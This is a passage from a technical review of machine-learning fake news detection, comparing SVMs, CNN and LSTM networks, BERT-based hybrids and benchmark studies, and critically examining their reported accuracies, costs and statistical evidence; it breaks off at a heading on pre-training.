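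Wani and colleagues conclude that pre-training on the target subject is important, but a difference of seven posts could easily be chance. They also tested another public BERT model trained on COVID-19 text, which scored 97.05%, making about 22 more errors than the ordinary BERT. So the style of the text or the details of the training must matter as well as the subject.

Moving from word vectors to BERT made a larger difference. The transformers beat the CNNs and LSTMs that Wani and colleagues trained on the same data by three to four percentage points, and some of those networks did worse than the organisers' SVM. Most of BERT's advantage here therefore seems to come from pre-training on general text, with a small additional gain from pre-training on tweets about the pandemic.

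Extra labelled data didn't help Glazkova and colleagues. When they added headlines from two other COVID-19 misinformation datasets to the training set, the F1 of their best CT-BERT model fell slightly, from 98.42% to 98.37% with one and 98.23% with the other. Perhaps those headlines differed too much from the competition's posts. A model can learn a subject's vocabulary from unlabelled tweets without also learning another dataset's definition of fake news.

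### The cost

The more accurate models needed far more computation. The table compares a linear SVM with 10,000 features, BERT-base and the winning ensemble. The storage figures assume four bytes per parameter, and the multiplication counts are rough estimates for a post of 40 tokens.

| | Linear SVM | BERT-base | Three CT-BERT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10,000 | 110 million | 1 billion |
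| Storage | 40 kilobytes | 440 megabytes | 4 gigabytes |
| Multiplications per post | 40 | 3.4 billion | 36 billion |

The SVM needs one multiplication for each word in the post, while BERT uses every parameter in its layers for every token.

Training times differ just as much. Patwa and colleagues ran all four of their conventional classifiers in about a minute on an ordinary processor. Müller and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning a BERT-type model usually takes an hour or two on a GPU, a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Glazkova and colleagues rented a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory through Google's Colab service. Training needs several times as much memory as storage, because the optimiser keeps extra numbers for every parameter.

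Pre-training takes far more computation than fine-tuning, but only one group has to do it. BERT-base took four days on 16 of Google's specialised TPU chips, and BERT-large took the same time on 64. The extra pre-training for CT-BERT took 120 hours on a smaller TPU system. Because Google and Müller et al. published their models, the teams in the competition only had to fine-tune them.

DistilBERT trades a little accuracy for a much smaller model. On a larger collection of COVID-19 posts, Dar and Hashmy report 84.3% accuracy for the SVM, 88.5% for DistilBERT and 89.7% for RoBERTa. DistilBERT achieved almost four fifths of RoBERTa's improvement over the SVM with about half the parameters (66 million compared with 125 million). Nearly doubling the parameters added only about one percentage point, which contradicts Dar and Hashmy's conclusion that performance is directly proportional to the number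 of parameters. In Wani and colleagues' experiments, DistilBERT and BERT were within about half a point of each other.

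## Convolutional and recurrent layers on top of BERT, 2020 to 2026

In standard fine-tuning, the classifier uses only BERT's final vector for the CLS token and ignores the vectors for all the other tokens. In about 2020, researchers began passing the whole sequence of vectors to the convolutional filters and LSTMs they had previously used with GloVe. These BERT hybrids have some of the highest reported scores in the field, including one of 100%. But few studies compare a hybrid with the same BERT fine-tuned without the extra layers, and the gains in those that do are small and uncertain. The extra layers seem more useful when BERT itself is not fine-tuned.

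### What the extra layers receive

Fliss and Bargougui's *An Effective Hybrid Text-Based Approach to Identify Fake News on Social Media* puts a convolutional layer and then an LSTM on top of BERT. The table shows the array size after each step. The parameter counts follow from the paper's settings.

| Step | Array after the step | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 128 tokens | 128 × 512 | None, if BERT stays fixed |
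| 32 filters of width 8 | 128 × 32 | 131,104 |
| LSTM with 32 units | 32 | 8,320 |
| Output for two classes | 2 | 66 |

The filters and the LSTM work as they do in a CNN-LSTM over GloVe vectors, except that this network pads the ends of the text to keep the number of positions at 128. The extra layers have about 139,000 parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as BERT-base. Fliss and Bargougui name BERT-base as their encoder, but they may have used a smaller version, because their vectors have 512 numbers and BERT-base's have 768.

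The main difference from the earlier networks is that each BERT vector includes information about the surrounding text. A filter of width 3 over GloVe vectors only has information about three words. In "Aniston did NOT get into fight with husband", such a filter can't cover both "not" and "fight", which are three words apart. BERT's vector for "fight" already includes information from the rest of the headline, so a filter can respond to the negation without covering "not".

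BERT's own layers can extract local phrases and connect distant parts of the text, which weakens the usual argument for adding convolutional filters for the phrases and an LSTM for the distant connections. A better argument for a hybrid is that the CLS vector has to summarise the whole text in 768 numbers, while the vectors for 128 tokens contain 98,304. Whether the classifier needs the additional numbers depends largely on how researchers train BERT.

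### Frozen and trainable BERT

Researchers can freeze BERT, which means that they keep its parameters fixed and train only the new layers, or they can train everything together.

We expect convolutional or recurrent layers to help a frozen BERT much more than a fine-tuned one. Suppose a phrase in the middle of an article is a good sign that the article is fake. Fine-tuning can increase the CLS token's attention to such phrases, so that the CLS vector carries the information to the classifier. A frozen BERT can't adapt in this way, and its CLS vector comes from a network trained to predict whether one passage follows another. But the vectors for the phrase's own tokens still contain the information, and a convolutional filter or an LSTM can learn to use it.

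It isn't always clear whether a study froze BERT or fine-tuned it. Fliss and Bargougui describe BERT as a technique for encoding features, which suggests that they froze it. But their learning rate of 0.00003 is typical of fine-tuning and would be very low for training small new layers alone.

Rawa and Sienkiewicz (2026), in *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic*, trained only the added layers for 10 passes over the data and then the whole network for another five. This order makes sense because the added layers start from random values, and their early errors could make BERT's parameters worse if BERT were trained from the beginning.

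Rawa and Sienkiewicz's network sorted COVID-19 rumours from news sites and Twitter into three classes, with an F1 of 0.88 for false rumours, 0.62 for unverified ones and 0.64 for true ones. These results correspond to an accuracy of about 76%, compared with 51% for labelling every rumour false. They didn't report a score for BERT without the added layers, so we can't tell how much those layers contributed.

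### FakeBERT

Rawa and Sienkiewicz adapted FakeBERT, which Kaliyar, Goswami and Narang published in 2021. FakeBERT applies several sets of convolutional filters, each of a different width, to the BERT vectors in parallel. Pooling and fully connected layers then turn the results into a prediction. *BerConvoNet* (2021) has a similar design, which feeds BERT vectors into a "multi-scale feature block".

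A simplified version shows what the parallel filters do. Suppose that BERT-base processes 512 tokens and the network has 128 filters each of widths 3, 4 and 5:

- The filters of width 3 fit in 510 positions and have 295,040 parameters.
- The filters of width 4 fit in 509 positions and have 393,344 parameters.
- The filters of width 5 fit in 508 positions and have 491,648 parameters.

If the network keeps only the highest output of each filter, the article becomes 384 numbers, which a final layer converts into scores for fake and real. The filters' different widths let the network respond to phrases of different lengths. Wang's CNN on LIAR had the same structure but used word2vec vectors and slightly narrower filters.

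This simplified network has about 1.2 million parameters on top of BERT. Reshi and Ali (2024) report in *An Efficient Fake News Detection System Using Contextualized Embeddings* that FakeBERT has 25.5 million. The parallel filters can account for only a small part of that, so FakeBERT adds much more to BERT than a few convolutions.

FakeBERT reached 98.90% accuracy on the Kaggle data, compared with 98.36% for FNDNet, the same group's earlier CNN over GloVe vectors. If both had been tested on a fifth of the 20,800 labelled articles, FakeBERT would have made about 46 errors and FNDNet about 68, a difference only slightly larger than chance would easily produce. Even if the improvement is real, FakeBERT changed both the word vectors and the arrangement of the filters, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

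Comparing FakeBERT with a plain BERT that has one linear layer and is fine-tuned on the same articles would show what the convolutions add. Reshi and Ali reproduce the FakeBERT paper's list of rival systems, which doesn't include such a model. It includes an SVM, logistic regression on single words, and several neural networks that don't use BERT. All of them were trained on labelled news, but none was fine-tuned from a pre-trained transformer.

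Some of the competing models' scores also come from other datasets. The 92% listed for Ahmed's linear SVM was measured on 2,000 election articles, not the Kaggle set. On data like the Kaggle set, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues got 94.8% from logistic regression with TF-IDF. Much of the apparent jump from 92% to 98.9% could therefore be due to the change of dataset.

### A perfect score

Fliss and Bargougui tested their hybrid on WELFake, the collection of 72,134 articles merged from several older datasets. They report 100% accuracy on the training, validation and test data. The test set was 30% of the collection, or about 21,600 articles, so even if they rounded the score, the model made very few errors.

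This score is hard to believe for any text-only method. Most of WELFake's labels depend on the publisher, so some are probably wrong. A model that had learned general differences between fake and real news should disagree with some of those wrong labels. Articles that appear in both the training and test sets could explain part of the score. Fliss and Bargougui removed punctuation and extra spaces before training, but they don't mention removing duplicates.

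They write that they tested other models on the same dataset as their own, and give accuracies of 87%, 92%, 93.5% and 98.9% for four of them. Reshi and Ali list exactly the same scores for these four systems, including Ahmed's 92% on election articles and FakeBERT's 98.9% on the Kaggle set. All four models are very unlikely to get the same scores again on a new dataset, so they probably copied the numbers from the original papers. The comparison also leaves out plain BERT, as FakeBERT's did.

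### AraBERT with and without a BiLSTM

*Fake news detection in Arabic media* (Alkudah et al., 2025) compares a fine-tuned AraBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on Arabic text, with a hybrid that adds a BiLSTM to the same encoder. The other studies left out this comparison. The data came from the Arabic Fake News Dataset, which has 606,912 articles from 134 websites. The articles are labelled by source, with 207,310 marked credible, 167,233 not credible and the rest undecided.

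The table shows the accuracies from four-fold cross-validation.

| Model | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.958 |
| AraBERT | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.970 |
| AraBERT + BiLSTM | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.975 |

On average, the hybrid scored half a percentage point higher, but it did better in only two of the four folds, equally well in one and two points worse in the other. A paired t-test on the four differences gives a t of about 0.5 and a p-value of about 0.7. An average difference this large would be common even if the BiLSTM had no effect.

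The scores also vary too much for a dataset of this size. Without the undecided articles, each fold would have about 94,000 test articles. Sampling error on that many is less than 0.1 percentage points, yet the accuracy of Naive Bayes ranges from 95% to 97%, and Naive Bayes has no random starting values that could explain the difference. We would expect this much variation from test sets of a few hundred articles, so the experiment may have used only a small sample of the dataset.

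Alkudah et al. report a larger gain in F1, from 97.0% to 98.0%, but the F1 scores are unreliable. In the second fold, the hybrid has a precision of 0.97, a recall of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.99. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall, even when all three are averaged over the two classes. If the reported precision and recall are correct, F1 is about 97.6% for the hybrid and 96.5% for AraBERT, which is still a gain of about one point.

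They attribute the improvement to the BiLSTM's ability to recognise sequences of words. But they describe the hybrid as extracting the CLS vector and passing it to the BiLSTM. A single vector isn't a sequence, so the BiLSTM would work like an ordinary feed-forward layer, as the "LSTM" that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues ran on word counts did. In another passage about the hybrid, they write only that "AraBERT embeddings" go into the BiLSTM, so it may have received the whole sequence.

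It is also unclear whether the two models were tuned with equal care. Alkudah et al. describe dropout, early stopping and a learning-rate schedule for the hybrid but give no such details for plain AraBERT. A schedule alone can raise a fine-tuned model's score by a few tenths of a point.

### Do the layers help a fine-tuned BERT?

Other comparisons with plain BERT don't settle whether extra layers help. Rai and colleagues (2022) added an LSTM to BERT and reported small gains on both parts of FakeNewsNet, PolitiFact and GossipCop. PolitiFact has only 1,056 articles, so if the test set was a fifth of them, a gain of two percentage points would be about four articles. GossipCop is a more useful test because it is larger. One percentage point on a fifth of it is about 44 articles, although differences between training runs could still account for some of that.

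*Towards COVID-19 fake news detection using transformer-based models* (Alghamdi et al., 2023) compares frozen and trainable versions of BERT and CT-BERT with added layers. Adding layers to a trainable model can improve COVID-19 fake news detection only slightly, because the model is already highly accurate without them. In experiments by Wani and colleagues on the Constraint competition data, a plain fine-tuned CT-BERT scored 98.36%, or about 35 errors in 2,140 posts. A hybrid that corrected five of those errors would gain 0.2 percentage points, but retraining the same model can change the score by that much.

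The extra layers also didn't help on harder data, where there was more room for improvement. In *Enhanced Multi-Class Detection of Fake News*, Li, Chun and Geller (2024) used 1,263 articles that fact-checkers had rated false, partially false, true or other. A CNN over BERT vectors was 47% accurate, while two versions of BERT were 48% and 49% accurate. All three were barely better than answering "false" every time, which would be right for 46% of the articles. When the researchers gave more weight to rare classes, the accuracy of the CNN over BERT vectors fell to 35%. They conclude that CNNs are better than BERT on this dataset, but their best CNN learned its own word vectors from the articles instead of using BERT's.

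The evidence so far gives little reason to add these layers to a BERT model that will be fine-tuned anyway. They may help slightly, but these experiments are too small or too poorly controlled to show it. Suppose plain BERT is 97% accurate, the hybrid is 97.5% accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 2% of the articles. Researchers would need a test set of about 6,000 articles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to train each model several times with different random seeds and tune both equally. They could also include a third model with ordinary dense layers of the same size, to check whether any gain comes from the convolutions or the LSTM and not just from the added parameters.

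### A frozen encoder on a small budget

Reshi and Ali got a much larger gain, probably with a frozen encoder. Their system, ConFaDe, runs an LSTM over vectors from ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters and produces vectors of 256 numbers. They compared the LSTM with a network of dense layers on several kinds of input, using the Kaggle data with 2,072 articles for testing. The table shows the number of errors in each test.

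| Input | Dense layers | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors learned from the articles | 103 | 146 |
| GloVe vectors | 130 | 140 |
| ELECTRA vectors | 47 | 2 |

(The paper gives an accuracy of 95.02% for both GloVe models, but these error counts correspond to 93.7% and 93.2%.)

The LSTM did worse than the dense layers on the first two inputs, but with ELECTRA it reduced the errors from 47 to 2 and raised accuracy from 97.7% to 99.9%. This improvement is far larger than sampling error could explain. However, Reshi and Ali reported the best of several configurations and don't say whether they chose it using the validation set or the test set.

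They also don't state whether ELECTRA was frozen, but two details suggest that it was. First, their layer table shows all 20,718 articles passing through ELECTRA together, and only later layers process them in batches of 64. Second, training the dense version took 2.7 minutes for about 30 passes over the data. A rough count of operations suggests that fine-tuning ELECTRA for that many passes would take their GPU at least nine minutes, even at its maximum speed.

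If ELECTRA was frozen, the result fits the explanation above. The dense layers may have received only one summary vector per article, while the LSTM received 128 token vectors. ELECTRA's pre-training includes no task on whole passages, so it wouldn't make a frozen summary vector especially informative. In that case, the LSTM's advantage may come from having more input rather than from using word order. Applying dense layers to the average or maximum of the 128 vectors would help test this. Fine-tuning ELECTRA-small with a single linear layer would show whether the LSTM is still useful when the encoder can adapt.

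Even without those tests, ConFaDe shows why a frozen encoder is attractive to a team with little computing power. The encoder needs to process each article only once, and the team can save the vectors and use them to train many small classifiers. ConFaDe's vectors would take up about 131 kilobytes per article, or 2.7 gigabytes for the whole collection. BERT-base vectors for 512 tokens would take 12 times as much space, about 33 gigabytes in total. ConFaDe's trainable layers have only 88,449 parameters, so they don't need a GPU with much memory.

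Counting the encoder, ConFaDe has about 14 million parameters and FakeBERT has 135.5 million. Reshi and Ali emphasise this difference. About four fifths of it comes from choosing ELECTRA-small over BERT-base, and the rest from using much smaller layers on top. A plain ELECTRA-small classifier would be just as small as ConFaDe.

### Long articles

A recurrent layer has a clearer purpose when an article is too long for BERT. Researchers can divide the article into sections that fit within BERT's limit and run BERT on each one separately, which turns an article of 5,000 tokens into 10 CLS vectors. BERT can't connect the sections because its self-attention works only within each one, but an LSTM can read the vectors in order and combine them into one prediction.

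The hybrids described above don't work this way. Fliss and Bargougui use an LSTM because, they say, it can retain information from long texts, but their network accepts only 128 tokens, a quarter of BERT's limit. ConFaDe has the same limit. Reshi and Ali acknowledge that it can't handle long texts and suggest applying it to the headlines of long articles, which would leave the LSTM only a dozen or so words to connect.

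## Side-by-side comparisons and which components matter, 2019 to 2026

Researchers who propose a new model usually choose its competitors and tune their own system more carefully, so their comparisons tend to favour it. Benchmark studies avoid some of this bias by running many existing models on the same data. In one large benchmark, Khan and colleagues got their best results from RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer. In another, *Evaluating Text Classification* (2024), Reusens, Stevens and colleagues ranked logistic regression with TF-IDF first for fake news. But on McIntire's articles, which both groups used, RoBERTa did best in both studies. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the other datasets, the features given to the simple models and the way the scores were combined.

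### Nineteen models on three datasets

Khan and colleagues posted their benchmark in 2019 and revised it in 2021. They tested eight traditional set-ups, six neural networks using GloVe vectors and five pre-trained language models. Each pre-trained model had a single linear layer on top, so the study includes no BERT hybrids. The table shows accuracy for eight of the models and for always predicting the more common label.

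| Model | LIAR, two classes | Fake or Real News | Combined Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common class | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Linear SVM, lexical features | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Naive Bayes, bigrams with TF-IDF | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| CNN | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| C-LSTM | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| ELMo | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| BERT | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
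| RoBERTa | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

C-LSTM is another name for a CNN-LSTM, and this one has the same settings as the 300-word example above. ELMo is an older pre-trained model built from BiLSTMs instead of a transformer.

RoBERTa's lead over Naive Bayes is clearest on Fake or Real News, where RoBERTa misclassified about 25 of the 1,267 test articles and Naive Bayes about 177. On the Combined Corpus, RoBERTa misclassified roughly 640 of the 15,910 test articles and Naive Bayes roughly 1,110. On LIAR, RoBERTa was only six percentage points more accurate than a program that always answers "real", and its two-point lead over Naive Bayes is not much larger than the sampling error.

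Khan and colleagues conclude that deep learning models generally outperform traditional ones. This is true of the traditional models that used lexical features, such as word count, average word length and number of exclamation marks, but much less true of Naive Bayes, the only traditional model that received TF-IDF weights. Naive Bayes with bigrams beat all six GloVe networks on LIAR, and only one network beat it on Fake or Real News, by one point. On the Combined Corpus, two networks did better, two tied and two did worse.

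Khan and colleagues never gave their SVM and logistic regression TF-IDF features. They therefore left out one of the strongest simple baselines, since a linear SVM with TF-IDF was the best of six classifiers in Ahmed's experiments. Their SVM scored 71% on the Combined Corpus using word lengths and punctuation counts. This result shows how little those features reveal, but it is very weak evidence about how well SVMs can detect fake news.

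On LIAR, the C-LSTM almost certainly gave every statement the same label. It had a precision of 0.29, a recall of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.38. If 54% of the test statements are real, a model that labels every statement real gets the same three scores when they are averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size. Its precision, for example, is 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29. The plain LSTM had identical scores. Since neither network probably learned to separate the classes, the results don't show whether convolutions help with short statements.

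The match also shows that the printed averages aren't the macro averages the paper defines. A model that always answers "real" has a recall of 1 for real statements and 0 for fake ones, which gives a macro recall of exactly 0.50. The difference is small on data this balanced, but it affects comparisons of the F1 scores with those from other studies.

The paper's discussion contains a more serious error. It reports 75% accuracy on LIAR for a hierarchical attention network (HAN) and calls it the best model on that dataset. The results table gives 57%, so the digits probably got swapped. An accuracy of 75% from the text alone would have been remarkable on LIAR.

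### Eleven set-ups and ten seeds

Reusens and colleagues compared 11 set-ups on 20 datasets, four of them about fake news. They tuned each set-up for each dataset and averaged the results of ten runs with different random seeds, so their scores depend less on luck than those of most studies in this field.

They used only the titles from GossipCop because many article texts were missing. They took 2,162 news articles from CoAID, a collection of COVID-19 misinformation. The table shows macro F1 for seven of the set-ups. FastText is a method for learning word vectors that, unlike GloVe, can produce vectors for words that were not in its training data.

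| Set-up | GossipCop titles | CoAID | LIAR, six grades | McIntire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Linear SVM, TF-IDF | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Random forest, TF-IDF | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression, fastText | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| CNN, fastText | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| BiLSTM, fastText | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
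| RoBERTa | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

The scores typically varied by about 0.01 between seeds, so the one-point gaps between logistic regression and RoBERTa on GossipCop and CoAID are weak evidence that either model is better. RoBERTa's seven-point lead on McIntire is much larger, and Reusens and colleagues report that it is significant against every other set-up except the random forest with TF-IDF. That exception is odd, since logistic regression had the same average score and variation as the random forest.

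Logistic regression has a slightly higher average F1 than RoBERTa over all four datasets (0.693 to 0.685), but RoBERTa leads when LIAR is excluded (0.867 to 0.850). RoBERTa's F1 of 0.14 on LIAR looks more like a training failure than a limit of the model, because it tied for the best accuracy on the same statements when Khan and colleagues sorted them into two classes. RoBERTa had a similar problem on several of the datasets for other tasks, where it gave nearly every text the most common label.

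To choose an overall winner, Reusens and colleagues ranked the set-ups from 1 to 11 on every dataset and every measure, then averaged the ranks. For fake news, logistic regression with TF-IDF came first with an average rank of 3.55. The random forest with TF-IDF had 3.64, the BiLSTM 4.55 and RoBERTa 5.95. They used the Nemenyi test, which treats two average ranks as different if they are further apart than a critical distance:

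CD = q √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

Here k is the number of set-ups, N is the number of rankings, and q is a constant, about 3.22 for 11 set-ups at the 95% level. The paper's critical distance of 3.22 corresponds to N = 22, the number of rankings we get from six measures on each of the three two-class datasets and four measures on LIAR.

The test finds no significant difference between logistic regression and RoBERTa, which are 2.40 ranks apart, but it does find one between the CNN and logistic regression with TF-IDF, which are 4.31 ranks apart. However, the 22 rankings aren't independent, because a set-up with high accuracy on CoAID will nearly always have a high F1 there too. If we count each dataset once, N is 4 and the critical distance rises to 7.55. No two of the 11 set-ups are that far apart, so four datasets are too few to rank them.

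Two of the six measures also lowered RoBERTa's overall ranking. RoBERTa had the best average rank for accuracy across all 20 datasets, but the worst across the 11 two-class datasets for the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model's probabilities separate the two classes. This is hard to explain, because a model that classifies well usually separates the classes well too. One possible cause is that the researchers calculated the area from RoBERTa's predicted classes instead of its probabilities. When they left out this measure and a related one, RoBERTa moved ahead of logistic regression in the ranking for all tasks.

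### Why the conclusions differ

Reusens and colleagues note that Khan and colleagues used different settings. That may explain some of the differences between individual scores, but the opposite conclusions can be explained without it. Both studies found that RoBERTa beat the best simple model on McIntire's articles, by 12 points in one study and seven in the other. The scores differed more than the ranking of the models, with RoBERTa at 98% accuracy in one study and an F1 of 0.90 in the other. Reusens and colleagues had 4,594 articles and Khan and colleagues had 6,335, so the data weren't identical.

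The traditional classifiers also had better features in the later study. All four used TF-IDF weights, whereas only one of the six types that Khan and colleagues tested did. The gap between RoBERTa and a typical traditional classifier is therefore very large in Khan and colleagues' study and small in the later one.

The remaining difference is the choice of datasets. GossipCop's titles are short, and nearly every set-up that Reusens and colleagues tried on them had an F1 between 0.71 and 0.77. On CoAID, the simple models already reached 0.95. A better model has less room to improve on either dataset than on full political articles, where logistic regression reached only 0.83.

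*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques* (Alghamdi, Lin and Luo, 2022) tested traditional classifiers, six neural networks, BERT and RoBERTa on LIAR, FakeNewsNet and a COVID-19 dataset. No technique scored best on all three, although BERT and RoBERTa were generally effective. This is consistent with the results above, in which neither transformers nor linear models always won.

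### Representation: word weights or word vectors?

Researchers can't tell from overall scores alone why one model beats another. RoBERTa differs from logistic regression with TF-IDF in its representation, classifier, pre-training and often text cleaning. To find out what the representation contributes, researchers have to keep the classifier the same.

Lee (2022), in *Better Reasoning Behind Classification Predictions with BERT for Fake News Detection*, removed the agency name from the Reuters stories in ISOT, converted each article into a single vector in several ways, and trained the same kind of linear layer on each type of vector. The table combines some of these results with those of two other studies. The word-vector column uses one vector per text, made by combining the vectors of its words. Scores are accuracy for ISOT and the Kaggle-type data, and macro F1 for the rest.

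| Study and data | Classifier | TF-IDF | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee: ISOT | Linear layer | 0.901 | 0.890 |
| Vijayaraghavan and colleagues: Kaggle-type articles | Logistic regression | 0.948 | 0.913 |
| Same | Dense network | 0.937 | 0.931 |
| Same | Random forest | 0.876 | 0.886 |
| Reusens and colleagues: GossipCop titles | Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Same: CoAID | Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.90 |
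| Same: CoAID | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Same: McIntire | Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With a linear classifier, TF-IDF beat averaged vectors in all five comparisons, by one to six points, probably because averaging dilutes the few revealing words. More flexible classifiers recover some of this loss. The dense network scored less than one point lower with averaged vectors than with TF-IDF, and gradient-boosted trees scored higher with the vectors on CoAID. The better representation therefore depends on the classifier, which is easy to miss when a study tests only one.

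Lee's score of 0.901 underestimates TF-IDF. Lee kept only 300 words, to match the 300 numbers in a GloVe vector, while the other studies kept thousands. Lee also trained the linear layer for at most two passes over the data, or about 560 updates, which may be too few for small TF-IDF weights. In the LightGBM study described earlier, a linear SVM with TF-IDF reached 99.4% on the full ISOT articles, although the agency name may have made that task easier.

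### Vectors that depend on context

Lee's most useful comparison is between two ways of representing an article with BERT. The first averages BERT's initial token vectors, before any self-attention. The second runs the tokens through all of BERT's layers and averages the final vectors. Both produce 768 numbers per article, and Lee kept BERT frozen in both cases. Accuracy was 88.6% with the initial vectors and 96.9% with the final ones. On a test set of about 8,980 articles, using the final vectors reduced the errors from roughly 1,020 to 280.

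BERT's initial vectors did no better than GloVe, so its advantage here comes from how its layers use context rather than from better vectors for individual words. The result also qualifies Dar and Hashmy's earlier finding that an SVM did worse with frozen BERT vectors than with TF-IDF. Averaging the final vectors of all the tokens may preserve more information than the CLS vector alone, although the two studies also used different data.

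*Two Stage Transformer Model for COVID-19 Fake News Detection and Fact Checking* (Vijjali, Potluri and colleagues, 2020) seems to show a similar order, but its numbers are easy to misread. Its system first finds a fact-checker's explanation relevant to a claim, then decides whether the claim agrees with it. The table shows accuracy for both stages.

| Model | Is the explanation relevant? | Does the claim agree with it? |
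|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.832 | 0.799 |
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 0.781 | 0.777 |
| BERT | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT | 0.927 | 0.956 |

The scores in the middle column measure how well a model matches a claim with an explanation on the same subject, which doesn't require judging whether the claim is true. The task in the last column is closer to fake news detection, but it isn't detection from the claim's text alone, because the model also receives the explanation.

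The comparison between TF-IDF and GloVe isn't controlled either. The TF-IDF version used word counts for the claim and the explanation, plus the similarity of their TF-IDF weights, and its network was smaller than the GloVe version's. The second stage had only 200 test examples, so the gap between 0.799 and 0.777 amounts to about four examples. BERT's lead is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the way the researchers made the true claims.

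The researchers made the true claims by rewriting false ones. For example, a claim that salty and sour foods make the virus burst and dissolve became a statement that such foods do not help prevent or cure COVID-19. If many of the rewritten claims contain "not", a model can do well by relying on that word. BERT could do this, but the TF-IDF version couldn't, because the researchers removed stop words with a standard list that includes "not".

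*From Misinformation to Insight (2025)* compares raw counts, TF-IDF, Doc2Vec (which learns one vector for a whole document) and BERT vectors across four datasets, using Naive Bayes, SVMs and random forests. BERT's scores varied least from one dataset to another, and Doc2Vec's varied most. Consistency is useful but doesn't show that a method is accurate, because random guessing would also score consistently across balanced datasets.

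### Classifier

Well-tuned classifiers that use the same text representation often differ by only a few points. With TF-IDF weights, the four traditional classifiers that Reusens and colleagues tested had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.77 on GossipCop and between 0.80 and 0.83 on McIntire. The range was wider on CoAID, from 0.89 to 0.95. Logistic regression was at or near the top on all three datasets.

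Ahmed, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches*, found even smaller differences. (This Ahmed is not the one who compared n-grams in 2017.) Their 12,520 texts combine New York Times articles with fake news collected from the fact-checking site of the news agency AFP. Logistic regression on word and bigram counts tied with an LSTM for the highest accuracy, 92.97%. The weakest of the seven models, a set of gradient-boosted trees, reached 91.01%, a difference of about 49 errors on a test set of about 2,500 texts. The researchers recommend logistic regression because it needs less computation and its coefficients show which words influenced a prediction. They didn't test BERT or repeat the runs.

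Decision trees are an exception to this pattern. Khan and colleagues gave the same lexical and sentiment features to a single tree and to AdaBoost, which combined 30 trees. AdaBoost raised accuracy from 51% to 56% on LIAR, from 65% to 72% on Fake or Real News and from 67% to 73% on the Combined Corpus. Since the features were the same, this is good evidence that the single tree was fitting chance patterns.

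Alotaibi, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning Approaches to Text-Based Verification for Digital and Fake News Detection*, report much larger differences. They ran five classifiers 20 times each on TF-IDF weights, using what appears to be the ISOT data.

| Classifier | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Dense network | 99.13 |
| CNN | 99.13 |
| LSTM | 98.59 |
| SVM, curved boundary | 90.22 |
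| Decision tree | 85.67 |

They conclude that deep learning significantly outperforms classical methods. Their statistical tests, based on 20 runs of each model, show that the differences are larger than the variation between runs. But the comparison leaves out linear models, the classical methods that work best with TF-IDF. The linear SVM that scored 99.4% on ISOT in the LightGBM study would have beaten all five models.

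### Network type

The CNN in this experiment also had no word order to learn from. A TF-IDF vector lists the vocabulary in a fixed order, usually alphabetical, so a filter that covers three neighbouring entries might combine "senate", "senator" and "send", even if these words are far apart in the article. The CNN scored the same as the dense network, as we would expect if the convolutions contributed nothing. Alotaibi and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent problem for their LSTM, which received no sequence of words.

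Khan and colleagues trained networks on GloVe vectors, with the words given in order. One of these networks, the C-LSTM, combines a CNN and an LSTM, which they also tested separately. On Fake or Real News, the C-LSTM and the CNN were both 86% accurate and the LSTM was 76% accurate. On the Combined Corpus, the C-LSTM was 95% accurate and the other two were 93% accurate. Adding an LSTM to the CNN therefore didn't improve accuracy on the smaller dataset, but improved it by about two points, or 320 articles, on the larger one.

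This is some of the better evidence for the CNN-LSTM, because the test set is large and the articles are long. It still doesn't show that the order of distant phrases matters. The BiLSTM matched the C-LSTM without any convolutions, and the networks differed in more than their layers. For example, the plain LSTM output 300 numbers and the BiLSTM 100. Khan and colleagues also describe early stopping and a falling learning rate only for the BiLSTM. These choices could account for part of the BiLSTM's nine-point lead over the LSTM on Fake or Real News.

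The HAN first combines words into a vector for each sentence, then combines the sentence vectors into one for the article, using attention at both levels. It could process up to 20 sentences of 100 words, while the LSTMs were limited to 300 steps. Still, it was only one point better than the CNN on Fake or Real News and one point worse on the Combined Corpus. Adding convolutions to the HAN changed accuracy by two points on LIAR and by one point or less on the other datasets.

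In their 2022 comparison, Alghamdi and colleagues started with a CNN, a BiLSTM and a BiGRU, which is a simpler relative of the BiLSTM with two gates instead of three. They then put the CNN in front of each recurrent network, and finally stacked all three. Every convolutional layer had 128 filters of width 5 and every recurrent layer had 128 units, so each stacked model differs from the next simpler one by a single layer. The stacked models still have more parameters than the single ones, so a gain could come from size alone.

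### Pre-training

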